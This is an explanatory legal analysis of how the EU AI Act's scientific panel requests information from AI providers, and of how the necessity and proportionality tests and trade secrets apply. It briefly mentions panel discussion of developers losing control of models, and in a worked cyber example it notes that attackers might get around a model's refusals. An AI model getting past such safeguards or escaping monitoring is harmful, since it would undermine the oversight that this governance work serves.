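# Information requests by expert panels to AI developers: the necessity and proportionality tests and who decides

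## The EU AI Act, its scientific panel and the information that developers hold

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. One part regulates developers of large AI models with many uses. To help enforce that part, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel may need facts that only a developer has, such as how much computing power went into a model or what went wrong in testing. It cannot order a developer to hand them over, but it can ask the Commission to do so. The Commission may agree if the panel shows that the information is necessary and proportionate for its work. The Commission's AI Office judges whether the panel has shown this, and takes the developer's trade secrets into account.

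### Models, providers and systemic risk

The Act defines a *general-purpose AI model* as a model of "significant generality" that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many products (Article 3(63), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*). Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are the obvious example. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

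The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule of thumb for borderline cases. A model normally counts as a general-purpose AI model if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That threshold is roughly the amount of computing needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. The rule has exceptions, both for models that meet these criteria and for models that don't, and it does not bind the courts.

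A *provider* is the company or body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model. Providers based outside the EU have the same duties, as the European Commission notes in its questions and answers on these models. A firm that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

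Developers have extra duties for models that pose *systemic risk*. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from a model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

A model can enter this class in two ways. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure above, has capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. The provider may argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate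 a model below the threshold, based on factors such as capability tests, the number of users and the model's access to tools. It does so on its own initiative or after a *qualified alert*, a reasoned warning from the scientific panel.

The provider usually has the decisive facts, such as the size of a training run, which outsiders can only estimate.

### What providers must write down, and who sees it

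The Act already requires providers to produce a lot of documentation. Article 53 (current wording on the European Commission's *Article 53* page) applies to general-purpose AI models in general, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk.

| What the provider must produce or do | Which models | Who receives it under these articles |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including training, testing and evaluation results | All, except some open-source models | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
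| Documentation on the model's capabilities and limits | All, except some open-source models | Companies that intend to build the model into their own systems |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | All | No recipient named |
| A summary of the content used for training | All | The public |
| Model evaluations, including documented adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | Systemic risk only | No recipient named |
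| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | Systemic risk only | No recipient named |
| Records and reports of serious incidents | Systemic risk only | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Systemic risk only | No recipient named |

The technical documentation is the most informative of these for an expert. It covers the model's architecture, the training process, the data used for training, testing and validation, the computing resources and the energy consumed. The open-source exception applies only if the provider publishes the model's parameters, architecture and usage information under a free licence and the model does not pose systemic risk. A smaller open model may therefore have no technical documentation to request, but its provider must still cooperate with the Commission.

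The training summary is the only item in the table that has to be made public. The legislators chose to keep much of what experts want to know private. Articles 53 and 55 apply the confidentiality rules of Article 78 to whatever the authorities obtain, including trade secrets. Even companies that build on a model receive documentation subject to the protection of trade secrets and *confidential business information*, the wider class of company information whose disclosure could seriously harm the company.

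Providers have reasons beyond commercial habit to keep this information private. A rival could copy a training method from a full description, and a detailed account of a model's weak points would help anyone who wanted to exploit them. But this secrecy limits outside experts. They can test a released model as any customer can, but they cannot see the provider's internal test results or incident records, so they cannot check what it publishes against what it knows.

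### The Commission, the AI Office and the panel

National authorities police many AI products, but Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive competence over general-purpose AI models, as a recital in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) confirms. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, does this work. The Act defines references to the Office as references to the Commission, so the same institution assesses the panel's request, through the Office, and issues the demand to the provider.

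Three other bodies have an advisory role. The AI Board is made up of member state representatives, and the AI Office reports to it on the panel's requests. The Advisory Forum includes industry, civil society and academia. The scientific panel provides technical expertise and is the only one of the three with a formal way to obtain information from companies.

Its tasks are in Article 68(3), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* reproduces in full. The panel advises and supports the AI Office, in particular by:

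- alerting it to possible systemic risks at EU level;
- helping to develop tools, methods and benchmarks for evaluating what models can do;
- advising on which models pose systemic risk, and on the classification of general-purpose models and systems more broadly;
- helping to develop other tools and templates;
- supporting national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check products on sale, at their request and in cross-border cases;
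- assisting with the EU safeguard procedure, which deals with disputes over national measures against an AI system.

These tasks require very different amounts of company information. An expert can draft a template without any. Advice on whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class is much harder to give without the provider's own figures and test results. The European Commission's page about the panel lists the subjects of a special meeting held on 9 October 2026: incidents in which developers lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Advising on these subjects without company information is harder still, because developers are likely to hold the best evidence.

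The Commission's call for experts ran from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission announced the appointments in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) on 1 June 2026, ten months after the model rules began to apply.

The panel's composition follows the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets out detailed rules for the panel. It can have up to 60 members, who serve two-year terms that the Commission can renew. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and each of these countries should have between one and three nationals on the panel if suitable candidates apply. The published list of 60 has 49 members from this group, one more than the minimum, and covers all 27 EU states.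 The other eleven include two nationals each of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, as chair and Nicolas Moës, from Belgium, as vice-chair. Under the regulation, the Commission appoints the chair and vice-chair on the panel's recommendation.

Most members of the scientific panel work in academia, and the rest in organisations linked to the public sector, in independent research or in civil society. None may be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one if that could affect their independence. Each publishes a declaration of interests and signs a declaration of confidentiality. The independence rule is reasonable, but it also means that members lack routine inside access to the companies they advise on.

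The panel relies on the Commission, which it advises, for its secretariat and its members' fees. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly run the secretariat. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office requested. Members may also start tasks, including alerts, on their own initiative, but the Commission does not pay them for these.

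### Two powers to request information

Article 91 contains both the Commission's ordinary power to request information and the power that the panel can trigger. The European Commission's *Article 91* page has the current wording. Under paragraph 1, the Commission may, on its own initiative, ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, or for any additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance".

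Under paragraph 3, the Commission may send a provider a request for information only "upon a duly substantiated request from the scientific panel", and only if access to the information is "necessary and proportionate for the fulfilment of the tasks" that the Act gives the panel. A rapporteur, the panel member who leads the task, makes the panel's request with the support of at least a third of the members.

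Paragraphs 1 and 3 differ mainly in purpose. Paragraph 1 serves the Commission's check on whether a provider obeys the law, while paragraph 3 serves the panel's tasks, several of which do not concern any particular provider's compliance. For example, a panel helping to design a benchmark for dangerous capabilities might want to know how a provider runs its own tests. Paragraph 3 fits that request, whereas paragraph 1 would be an awkward basis for it because nobody suspects the provider of wrongdoing.

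In exchange, the panel faces a more explicit test. It has to substantiate its request, and the word "proportionate" appears only in the paragraph on panel requests. EU institutions must act proportionately anyway, so the word may matter mainly because it gives the AI Office an express ground for refusing the panel's request. Under both paragraphs, the Commission "may" act but is not obliged to, even where the conditions are met.

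Paragraph 3 also appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)", but Article 68(2) sets out who can be a member, and the tasks are in Article 68(3). The implementing regulation refers to Article 68(3) in a recital on these requests, and only that reading makes sense of the provision. A provider that did not want to answer might still rely on the wording, but a court seems unlikely to give that argument much weight.

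### When the rules apply, and what the 2026 amendments changed

The duties on providers and the provisions on the panel have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 91 has applied only since the general application date of 2 August 2026, because its chapter is not among those that apply early under Article 113, which *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces as amended. The fines in Article 101 started on the same day. Providers therefore had duties for a year without facing fines or requests under Article 91. During that year, the AI Office offered to work with providers, especially those that had signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show compliance. It promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

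Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 comply with the Act. It is less clear whether the panel can trigger a request about these older models before then. Paragraph 3 does not depend on a compliance check, which suggests that the panel can. But the duty to answer is an obligation under the Act, and a provider could argue that the grace period covers it. The question matters less as providers release newer models, which the grace period does not cover.

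The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as certain uses of biometrics, to December 2027 and August 2028, but not those for general-purpose AI models. It left Articles 51 to 55, 68, 78, 88 to 94 and 101 unchanged.

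Some of the amending act's changes are relevant to the panel. The act entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources" for enforcement, without naming a sum. It also aligns the fees that member states may have to pay for the panel's help with the rates that the Commission pays. The largest change gives the AI Office new powers to demand information, inspect premises and order access when the same company makes both an AI system (the finished product) and its underlying model. The panel has no role in triggering these powers.

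## How the panel makes a request

Article 15 of Implementing Regulation 2025/454, the European Commission's rules for the panel, sets out how the panel asks for a provider's information. The panel addresses this *request for assistance* to the AI Office, never to the provider. To make one, the panel needs a task, a rapporteur for that task, the backing of a third of its members and a document stating who is asking and why.

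### From a task to a written request

The request must serve one of the tasks in Article 68(3) of the Act. A task can come from the AI Office, a national market surveillance authority that wants the panel's help, or the panel's own members. One of the tasks is to warn the AI Office about systemic risks, so the panel can request information to decide whether to issue a qualified alert.

Only the rapporteur can send the request, not the two contributors or the chair of the panel. The Commission chooses rapporteurs and contributors based on their expertise, availability, conflicts of interest and any security concerns. It must consult members before appointing them, and members can say which tasks interest them.

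The rapporteur then needs authorisation from at least one third of the members, which is 20 of the current 60. The third is calculated from all members, including those who miss a meeting or don't vote, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The rapporteur and contributors are members too, and nothing in the rule excludes them from the count. If all three are in favour, they need 17 more members.

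Article 91(3) of the Act has no voting rule and refers only to a request "from the scientific panel", so a provider might object that 20 members out of 60 are not the panel. This objection is hard to sustain because Article 68(5), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, required the Commission to lay down how "the scientific panel and its members" can request assistance. The legislators evidently expected that less than the whole panel might do so.

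The request must name the rapporteur and the contributors and state the purpose. It must also show that the rapporteur cannot do the task without the information, and that the request covers no more than the task requires. Only the people named may see what the provider sends, and the rapporteur must promise to use it only for the stated purpose. The rapporteur therefore has some reason to describe the purpose broadly, but a broad purpose makes it harder to show that each document is needed.

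Suppose the AI Office asks the panel whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. The rapporteur finds that the provider has published test scores but no figure for the computing power used in training. She drafts a request for that figure and the records behind it, explains why outside estimates are too rough to settle the question, and circulates the draft. Once 20 members agree, she can send it to the AI Office.

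Article 91(3) mistakenly refers to Article 68(2) instead of Article 68(3), which lists the panel's tasks, but this error is unlikely to stop a request. Article 15 of the panel's rules cites Article 68(3) without comment. Those rules are a Commission implementing regulation, which cannot amend the Act, so they show only how the Commission reads it. But Article 68(2) mentions expertise "necessary for the tasks set out in paragraph 3", so a reader who follows the wrong reference will still find the right list.

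### Who appoints the rapporteur

The panel's rules are inconsistent about who appoints the rapporteur.

| Provision of Regulation 2025/454 | What it concerns | Who appoints | Role of the panel's chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recital 6 | Tasks in general | Chair and Secretariat | Appoints jointly |
| Article 7(2) | Tasks under Article 68(3) | Commission | Gives advice |
| Article 14(4) | Help for national authorities | Commission, under Article 7 | Gives advice |
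| Article 15(2) | Requests for assistance | Secretariat | None mentioned |
| Article 19(4) | Follow-up to a qualified alert | Secretariat | Gives advice |

The mismatch probably arose during drafting. The European Commission published its *Draft implementing regulation* (2024) for comment in October 2024. *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, quotes a version of Article 7 in which the Secretariat appointed rapporteurs after consulting the chair. Recital 6 already named the chair and the Secretariat, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024). The Commission seems to have replaced the Secretariat with itself in Article 7 and left the other provisions unchanged.

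A provider could argue that a request is invalid because the Commission, rather than the Secretariat, appointed the rapporteur. The argument is weak because the Secretariat is part of the Commission. The Commission could also easily remove the problem by having the Secretariat sign each appointment after consulting the chair.

The panel cannot choose its own rapporteur under any of the binding provisions. Recital 6 gives the chair a say in the choice, but recitals only help to interpret a regulation. The Commission therefore selects the only person who can make a request, and later decides through the AI Office whether to grant it.

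### Tasks that members start themselves

Under Article 7(2), members may begin alerts and other tasks "at any time" on their own initiative. This partly answers the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE, 2024), which asked during the consultation whether the panel could issue opinions without the AI Office's review. But members cannot request information for a task until the Commission appoints a rapporteur.

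The Commission can probably appoint a rapporteur for a task that panel members start on their own initiative, although this is not obvious. The first sentence of Article 7(2) allows an appointment "for each task" under Article 68(3), whoever started it. Article 9 supports this reading. Under it, rapporteurs and contributors are paid only if the AI Office requested the task, and that condition would be redundant if every rapporteur worked on a requested task. A less convincing reading is that Article 7(2) creates an informal track with no rapporteurs, because it covers members' own initiatives in a separate sentence.

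A self-started task can probably support a request, but only if the Commission cooperates. When the AI Office accepts a national authority's call for help, the Commission *shall* appoint a rapporteur and two contributors. For other tasks it *may* do so, and it has no deadline. If it makes no appointment, the members never reach the stage of making a request, so the AI Office has nothing to refuse and the duty to give reasons for a refusal does not apply.

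There is no public sign that the Commission has blocked a task this way. At the panel's meeting on 23 November 2026, members could propose topics for future work "for discussion with the AI Office", according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Members who expect to need company information would do well to ask for a rapporteur when they propose a topic.

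### The rules of procedure

The panel's rules of procedure could settle several of these points. Article 8 requires the panel to adopt them by simple majority, "on a proposal by and in agreement with the Secretariat", so the panel cannot adopt them without the Secretariat's consent. The rules must cover how members carry out tasks and how they vote, and the Secretariat must publish them on a Commission website without undue delay.

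No such rules appear to be public yet. The European Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, has the members' names, biographies and declarations, but no rules of procedure. The Commission's account of the November meeting does not mention any either. The panel may still be working on them, or it may have adopted them without the Secretariat publishing them. The other two advisory bodies are further along. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Advisory Forum adopted its rules on 16 November and the AI Board endorsed new ones two days later.

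Article 15 allows a request only where a third of the members, or 20 of the 60 experts, "have authorised" the rapporteur. Article 8 mentions a *silence procedure*, in which members who do not object by a deadline count as agreeing. With part-time experts, this would make it much easier to reach 20, but it's doubtful that saying nothing amounts to authorising someone. A cautious rapporteur would collect 20 explicit approvals.

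The rules could also clarify whether members approve the final text of a request or only the idea of making one, and how members with a task of their own ask for a rapporteur. They could not lower the one-third threshold, because the regulation itself sets it.

### Other ways to reach a provider's information

The panel can also gather evidence from providers and other stakeholders at a hearing, which the chair may have the Secretariat organise if at least three members ask. Providers do not have to attend, and the Commission must publish the conclusions, so a hearing is a poor way to obtain confidential test results. It may still suit general questions, such as how the industry measures computing power.

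Two other routes involve the Commission's compulsory powers.

| | Request for assistance | Qualified alert | Appointment to an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The rapporteur, with 20 of 60 members | At least 31 of 60 members | The Commission |
| Purpose | Any of the panel's tasks | To warn of a risk, or of a model that meets the conditions for systemic risk | To check compliance or investigate systemic risks |
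| What the Commission may demand | Documents and information | Documents, information, access to the model and corrective measures | Access to the model |
| Who on the panel sees the material | The rapporteur and contributors | Not specified | The members whom the Commission appoints |

#### Qualified alerts

To issue an alert, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a particular model creates a specific risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The European Commission's *Article 90* page lists what the alert must contain: a contact point at the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, and any other information the panel considers relevant, which can include material that members gathered themselves.

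The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, which also lets it correct or withdraw the alert later. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can ask for more information, in which case the two weeks start only once it has received everything. If it decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, and the Secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert. The regulation does not require it to explain why, although it must give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for assistance. The Future of Life Institute had asked for a public summary of the decision on each alert, but the final regulation does not provide for one.

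After an alert, the Commission can use all its powers over providers of general-purpose AI models, from information requests to evaluations and corrective measures. It could use most of them without an alert. The main difference is that it may now act to assess the panel's warning, even if it does not suspect the provider of breaking the law. The Commission would also find it awkward to ignore a formal warning from most of its own experts.

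However, an alert is an unreliable way for the panel itself to get information. The provider sends its answer to the Commission, and nothing in the regulation entitles the panel to see it. Even the rapporteur and contributors who advise on the follow-up have no express right to see it.

The panel could request information and then issue an alert based on what it finds, but the access rules make this difficult. If a rapporteur obtained a provider's internal test results and found them alarming, she would need 31 votes for an alert. Only she and the contributors could read the results, and their duty of confidentiality has no exception for voting members. The other members would have to rely largely on the judgement of three people. The problem is less serious than it looks only because the AI Office has the same documents and can act on them without an alert.

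#### Evaluations by individual members

The AI Office gets its deepest access to a model by evaluating it. After consulting the AI Board, it can evaluate a model if the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. It can also do so to investigate the systemic risks of a model classed as having such risks, in particular after an alert about a concrete risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* page adds that the Commission may appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to carry out the evaluation.

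The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July 2026, specifies what evaluators can get. The Commission may demand:

- access through application programming interfaces, the channels by which other software sends queries to a model;
- internal access, up to and beyond what the provider's own employees have;
- the source code;
- the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves;
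- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the means to inspect and change the state of the system while someone is using it.

The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, so the Commission cannot automatically demand every item on the list. Its decision must specify the technical means and the time limit. It can also set minimum speeds, because a provider could otherwise use a slow connection to obstruct a large set of tests. The provider must not impose limits that seriously hamper the evaluation. The Commission can also order the provider to switch off logging so that it cannot see what the evaluators are testing.

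Access to the model goes much further than a request for assistance, which yields only documents and information. A provider's report on its safety tests covers the tests the provider chose to run and gives the provider's description of the results. An evaluator with access to the model can repeat those tests, change them and run others the provider never thought of.

Panel members are convenient candidates for this work because the Commission can appoint them directly, whereas it normally has to recruit evaluators through an open call or a procurement procedure. It must still check their security arrangements and their independence, including any contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can submit reasoned objections to the choice of expert, but the panel's own rules don't give it that right over the choice of a rapporteur.

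A panel member appointed to carry out an evaluation works for the Commission, not for the panel. The panel does not vote on the evaluation, set its questions or have any right to its results, and the member must keep the provider's information confidential. If the appointment could compromise the member's impartiality in a current panel task, the Commission must give that task to someone else, so the panel could lose the colleague who knows most about the model. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on control over AI agents, concludes that the panel can raise concerns but has no independent power to compel access. This is right, especially for evaluations, which the panel cannot trigger directly.

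### Why a request needs fewer votes than an alert

The Act sets no voting threshold for requests or alerts, so the Commission chose both. In the recitals to the panel's rules, it justifies requiring a majority for alerts by their "relevance and possible implications" for the provider. An alert can lead to an investigation, and a provider takes on extra duties if its model is classified as posing systemic risk. The recitals give no reason for the one-third threshold for requests, so it has to be inferred from the contrast with alerts.

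The Commission's 2024 draft required a qualified majority for alerts. The Future of Life Institute called this threshold unnecessarily high, because an alert does not automatically put a model in the systemic-risk class, and warned that the panel might miss real dangers while it deliberated. The final version requires only a simple majority, or 31 votes.

The AI Office reviews both alerts and requests, so its review does not explain the remaining gap. A request can harm the provider, because answering it may take many hours of staff time and an incorrect or misleading answer can lead to a fine.

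A better explanation is that members vote on different things in an alert and a request. In an alert, the panel tells the Commission that it suspects a problem with a particular model, and it's reasonable to expect most members to agree. In a request, some members say that they lack the facts to do their work. If a request also needed 31 votes, a minority with a well-founded worry would have to convince most of the panel before it could get the evidence most likely to convince them.

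## What necessity and proportionality require

Article 91(3) of the AI Act allows a panel request only where access to the information is "necessary and proportionate", but the Act defines neither word. The European Commission partly clarified them in Article 15(3) of the panel's rules, under which the rapporteur must substantiate that a refusal "will prevent" her from carrying out her task, and that the "amount, scope, granularity and type" of the information do not exceed what the task needs.

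### The two conditions in Article 15(3)

If "will prevent" is read literally, a rapporteur's request would fail whenever she could write some kind of opinion without the document. An expert nearly always can. For example, she could write that a model is "probably" dangerous based on public tests. Hardly any request connected with advice would succeed on that reading.

A more sensible test is whether a refusal would prevent the rapporteur from doing her task properly. The Commission must select panel members for their ability to work "diligently, accurately and objectively", and guessing when the facts exist would not be accurate work. Recital 12 of the rules is also milder than Article 15(3), since it calls only for the request to explain why the information is necessary. The necessity condition still excludes documents that would merely be interesting or save time. A careful rapporteur would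 state the question she cannot answer, list the sources she has tried, such as published reports and her own tests of the released model, and explain why they do not answer it.

Whether a request is necessary depends largely on how the AI Office or the panel has worded the task. If the task is to review the public evidence on a model's hacking skills, the rapporteur needs nothing from the provider. If it is to check whether the provider was right to conclude that the model is safe, she needs the provider's evidence. The AI Office words many of the tasks, so it can influence the outcome before anyone drafts a request. But the test is whether the rapporteur needs the information for her own task, so the Office can't refuse merely because its staff could do the analysis themselves.

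The limit on what she may ask for has four parts:

- *amount* is the number of documents or records, such as 30 test transcripts instead of 10,000;
- *scope* is what they cover, such as cyber tests of the released version instead of all tests of all versions;
- *granularity* is the level of detail, such as the total computing power used in training instead of a daily log;
- *type* is the kind of material, such as a report instead of the raw data behind it.

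Article 15(1) refers to access "to the extent" that it is necessary and proportionate, which suggests that the AI Office can grant part of a request that goes too far. Authorities often narrow their demands in this way. In a competition investigation of Meta, the Commission cut the number of people whose files it wanted searched from 58 to 3 (Alessi, 2026, *T-451/20*).

### The general test in EU law

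Proportionality is also a general limit on what EU institutions may do. The Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Principle of Proportionality* names its three elements as suitability, necessity and proportionality in the strict sense. A measure must be capable of achieving its aim, the authority must choose the least onerous measure that would achieve it, and the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. The standard formula appears in the Court of Justice's *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), which concerned a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals.

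The principle of proportionality has a basis in both the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, reproduced in *Title I Common Provisions*, provides that EU action "shall not exceed what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties". In *Balancing Competences*, Petersen and Chatziathanasiou write that this article mainly protects the autonomy of member states, and that the Court of Justice is deferential when it reviews measures of EU institutions.

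A company that wants to resist a request therefore has a better basis in Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Union, 2012), which covers limits on rights such as the freedom to conduct a business. A limit must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, be necessary, and genuinely serve the general interest or protect the rights of others. The EU's General Court applied these conditions to an information request when Meta complained that the Commission's demand for documents invaded privacy.

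The courts developed the last element, the weighing of disadvantages against the aim, which neither the Treaty article nor the Charter article spells out. In its guidelines, the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2019) quotes an Advocate General, a legal adviser to the Court of Justice, who traced this element to Article 52(1) and settled case law.

This history helps explain why Article 15(3) leaves out the weighing. Its limit on amount, scope, granularity and type closely follows the Treaty's wording, which also leaves out the weighing.

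| Element of the general test | Question for a panel request | What the rapporteur must substantiate | What is left to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitability | Could the information help with the task? | Nothing separate, but she cannot need information that is useless to her | Whether the information would answer her question |
| Necessity | Could she do the task without it, or with less? | Both conditions in Article 15(3) | Whether a less burdensome source or form exists |
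| Balance | Do the provider's burden and the risk to its secrets outweigh the purpose? | Nothing | The whole question |

Both conditions in Article 15(3) concern necessity, although the article presents them as the way to demonstrate "necessity and proportionality". A request can meet both and still fail when the AI Office weighs the burden on the provider.

Leaving the balance to the Office is practical because it can find out how many hours a provider would need to gather its records and how much a rival would gain from them. A rapporteur doesn't know these things, but Article 91(2) allows the Office to open a *structured dialogue* with the provider before it sends a request. The rapporteur may know better than the Office what could go wrong if her advice is mistaken. She would be wise to explain in the request how serious the possible harm is and which decision depends on her advice, although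 no rule obliges her to. Otherwise the Office may compare a detailed account of the burden on the provider with one line about the panel's purpose.

Proportionality also depends on who bears the burden. Under Article 14 of the same rules, a national authority that wants the panel's help must show that its request is necessary and proportionate. For these requests, the AI Office considers how much time the experts have and whether all member states get a fair share of it.

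### Where trade secrets enter the test

Article 16(1) of the panel's rules, which governs the actual decision, makes secrecy part of the assessment. It requires the AI Office to assess necessity and proportionality "taking into account" the need to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Recital 12 has the same structure. A provider could still argue that secrecy is a separate condition, which a request must meet after it has passed the necessity and proportionality test. Article 15(1) gives this argument some support, because it refers to necessity and proportionality first and then requires "due regard" for the need to protect secrets in a separate clause.

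Whether secrecy is part of the test or considered separately affects the panel in two ways. First, a strong need can outweigh secrecy if both are weighed in the same test, whereas a separate secrecy check could block a request that the Office had already found proportionate. Second, the panel is more likely to learn why its request was refused if secrecy is part of the test, because the Office must give reasons when it finds that a request is not necessary and proportionate. The rules don't require reasons if the Office finds that a request passes the test and then declines to act on it.

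If the rapporteur can't do her task without a document, such as a test record, she needs it even if it is a trade secret. A provider therefore can't rebut that need by objecting only that the document is secret. Secrecy matters when the Office chooses between forms of the information that would serve her equally well, and when it weighs the remaining risk against the purpose of the request.

After the provider has answered, the AI Office can still refuse access if the rapporteur's description of how she will handle the material points to foreseeable security or confidentiality risks. This check concerns her precautions, and the Office should not use it to reconsider whether she needs the information.

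### A stricter test than the Commission's own

In the European Commission's reproduction of Article 91(1) of the Act, the word "necessary" applies only to additional information, not to the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require. The Commission can therefore request that documentation without first showing a particular need for it, although the general principle of proportionality still applies.

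Unlike the Commission, the panel must justify access to everything under Article 91(3), including documents that the provider already has to keep ready for the AI Office. For example, the Commission can ask for the training compute figure, which the European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) requires providers to document, but a rapporteur has to show that she can't do her task without it.

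A stricter test is defensible for requests unrelated to a provider's compliance, because the provider still bears the burden of answering and the material goes to people outside the Commission. These arguments are much weaker for the required documentation. The provider has already written it, and only the rapporteur and two contributors, all bound by confidentiality, would read it.

The AI Office cannot fully solve the problem by making the request itself under Article 91(1), because the access rules in Article 17 cover only information the Commission requested after a request for assistance.

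### A worked example

Suppose the AI Office asks the panel whether a new model could help unskilled people carry out serious cyberattacks. The model is already in the systemic-risk class, and its provider has signed the Code of Practice. In a published two-page summary, the provider reports that the model solved 12% of the hardest hacking tasks and concludes that it is safe to release. To check that conclusion, the rapporteur drafts a request for five items.

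| Item | Would a refusal prevent the task? | Does it exceed what the task needs? | Narrower form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation report | Yes | Yes, if it covers other risks | The chapters on cyber risk |
| Full test transcripts | Yes, if she gets no transcripts at all | Yes | A random sample, with dangerous details redacted |
| Training compute estimate | No | Yes, because the task needs none of it | None |
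| Source code | Not for the training code, but possibly for the scoring software | Yes | The scoring software, viewed under supervision |
| Model weights | No | Yes | Permission to run the model, through an evaluation |

#### The evaluation report

The published figure of 12% is hard to interpret without the test conditions. A model that gets one attempt and no tools may fail a task that it would solve with ten attempts and good hacking software. Specialists call the effort to bring out a model's full abilities *elicitation*. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that the Code requires elicitation to match what likely attackers could do. Testers can, for example, give the model more computing power during the test, add tools or train it further.

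A longer summary could be enough if it gave these conditions for every cyber test. The rapporteur would then find it hard to justify requesting the full report. With only the two-page version, she has a good case for requesting the chapters on cyber risk. She does not need the provider's tests for biological weapons or its plans for future models.

The AI Office may already have what she wants. Under the Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, signatories write a *Model Report* with all evaluation results relevant to systemic risks and an account of how they ran and scored the tests. They give the report to the Office by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. They may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

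If the Office can lawfully share its copy, a new demand to the provider is unnecessary. But because Article 17 covers only material obtained through a panel request, the Office might prefer to ask the provider formally for a document it already has. This would be clumsy, though it would take the provider almost no effort.

#### The test transcripts

A transcript is a step-by-step record of what the model did during a test. The rapporteur needs some transcripts because a score doesn't show why the model failed. The model may have lacked the skill, refused to help, run out of time or been given a broken tool. An attacker might get around a refusal, so a model that failed mainly because it refused could be far more dangerous than its score suggests.

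She does not need all the transcripts. The Code already commits signatories to include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation in the Model Report, and to supply a "sufficiently large number" if the AI Office asks. She can help justify a number by calculating how likely the sample is to include a refusal wrongly counted as a failure. If a share *p* of the failures were really refusals, a random sample of *n* failures would have a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of including at least one. If one failure in ten were a refusal, she would have a 41% chance of seeing one with five transcripts and a 96% chance with thirty. She could therefore easily defend a request for thirty, but would need a special reason to request ten thousand.

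The rarity of a behaviour could be a special reason to ask for more than thirty transcripts. If she were looking for something that happens once in a thousand attempts, thirty transcripts would give her only about a 3% chance of finding it. She could then ask the provider to search the whole set and send only the matches, which would still avoid a full copy.

Redaction would help with transcripts that contain working attack code. She can usually tell why the model failed without seeing the code, so the provider could remove it. But she would need the code to check whether an attack that the provider scored as a failure would in fact have worked.

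#### The training compute estimate

The amount of computing power used in training is the easiest item for the provider to supply, but requesting it fails the necessity test. The figure is a rough guide to a model's general ability, while the rapporteur is judging one particular skill, for which test results are much better evidence. She doesn't need it to classify the model either, because the model is already in the systemic-risk class. Rounding the number or showing it to her in a secure room would reduce the burden on the provider but would not make the figure necessary.

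The result would be different if she were advising on whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, where the figure could be decisive.

#### The source code

The code that trains a model could be among the developer's most valuable secrets, and the rapporteur would learn little from it about whether the finished model can break into a computer system. The software that scores the tests is more relevant, because if it counts an attack as successful only when the model produces an exact line of text, it may miss other successful attacks. A written description of the scoring rules might be enough to check this. If the description is vague or conflicts with the transcripts, the rapporteur has grounds to look at the scoring software itself.

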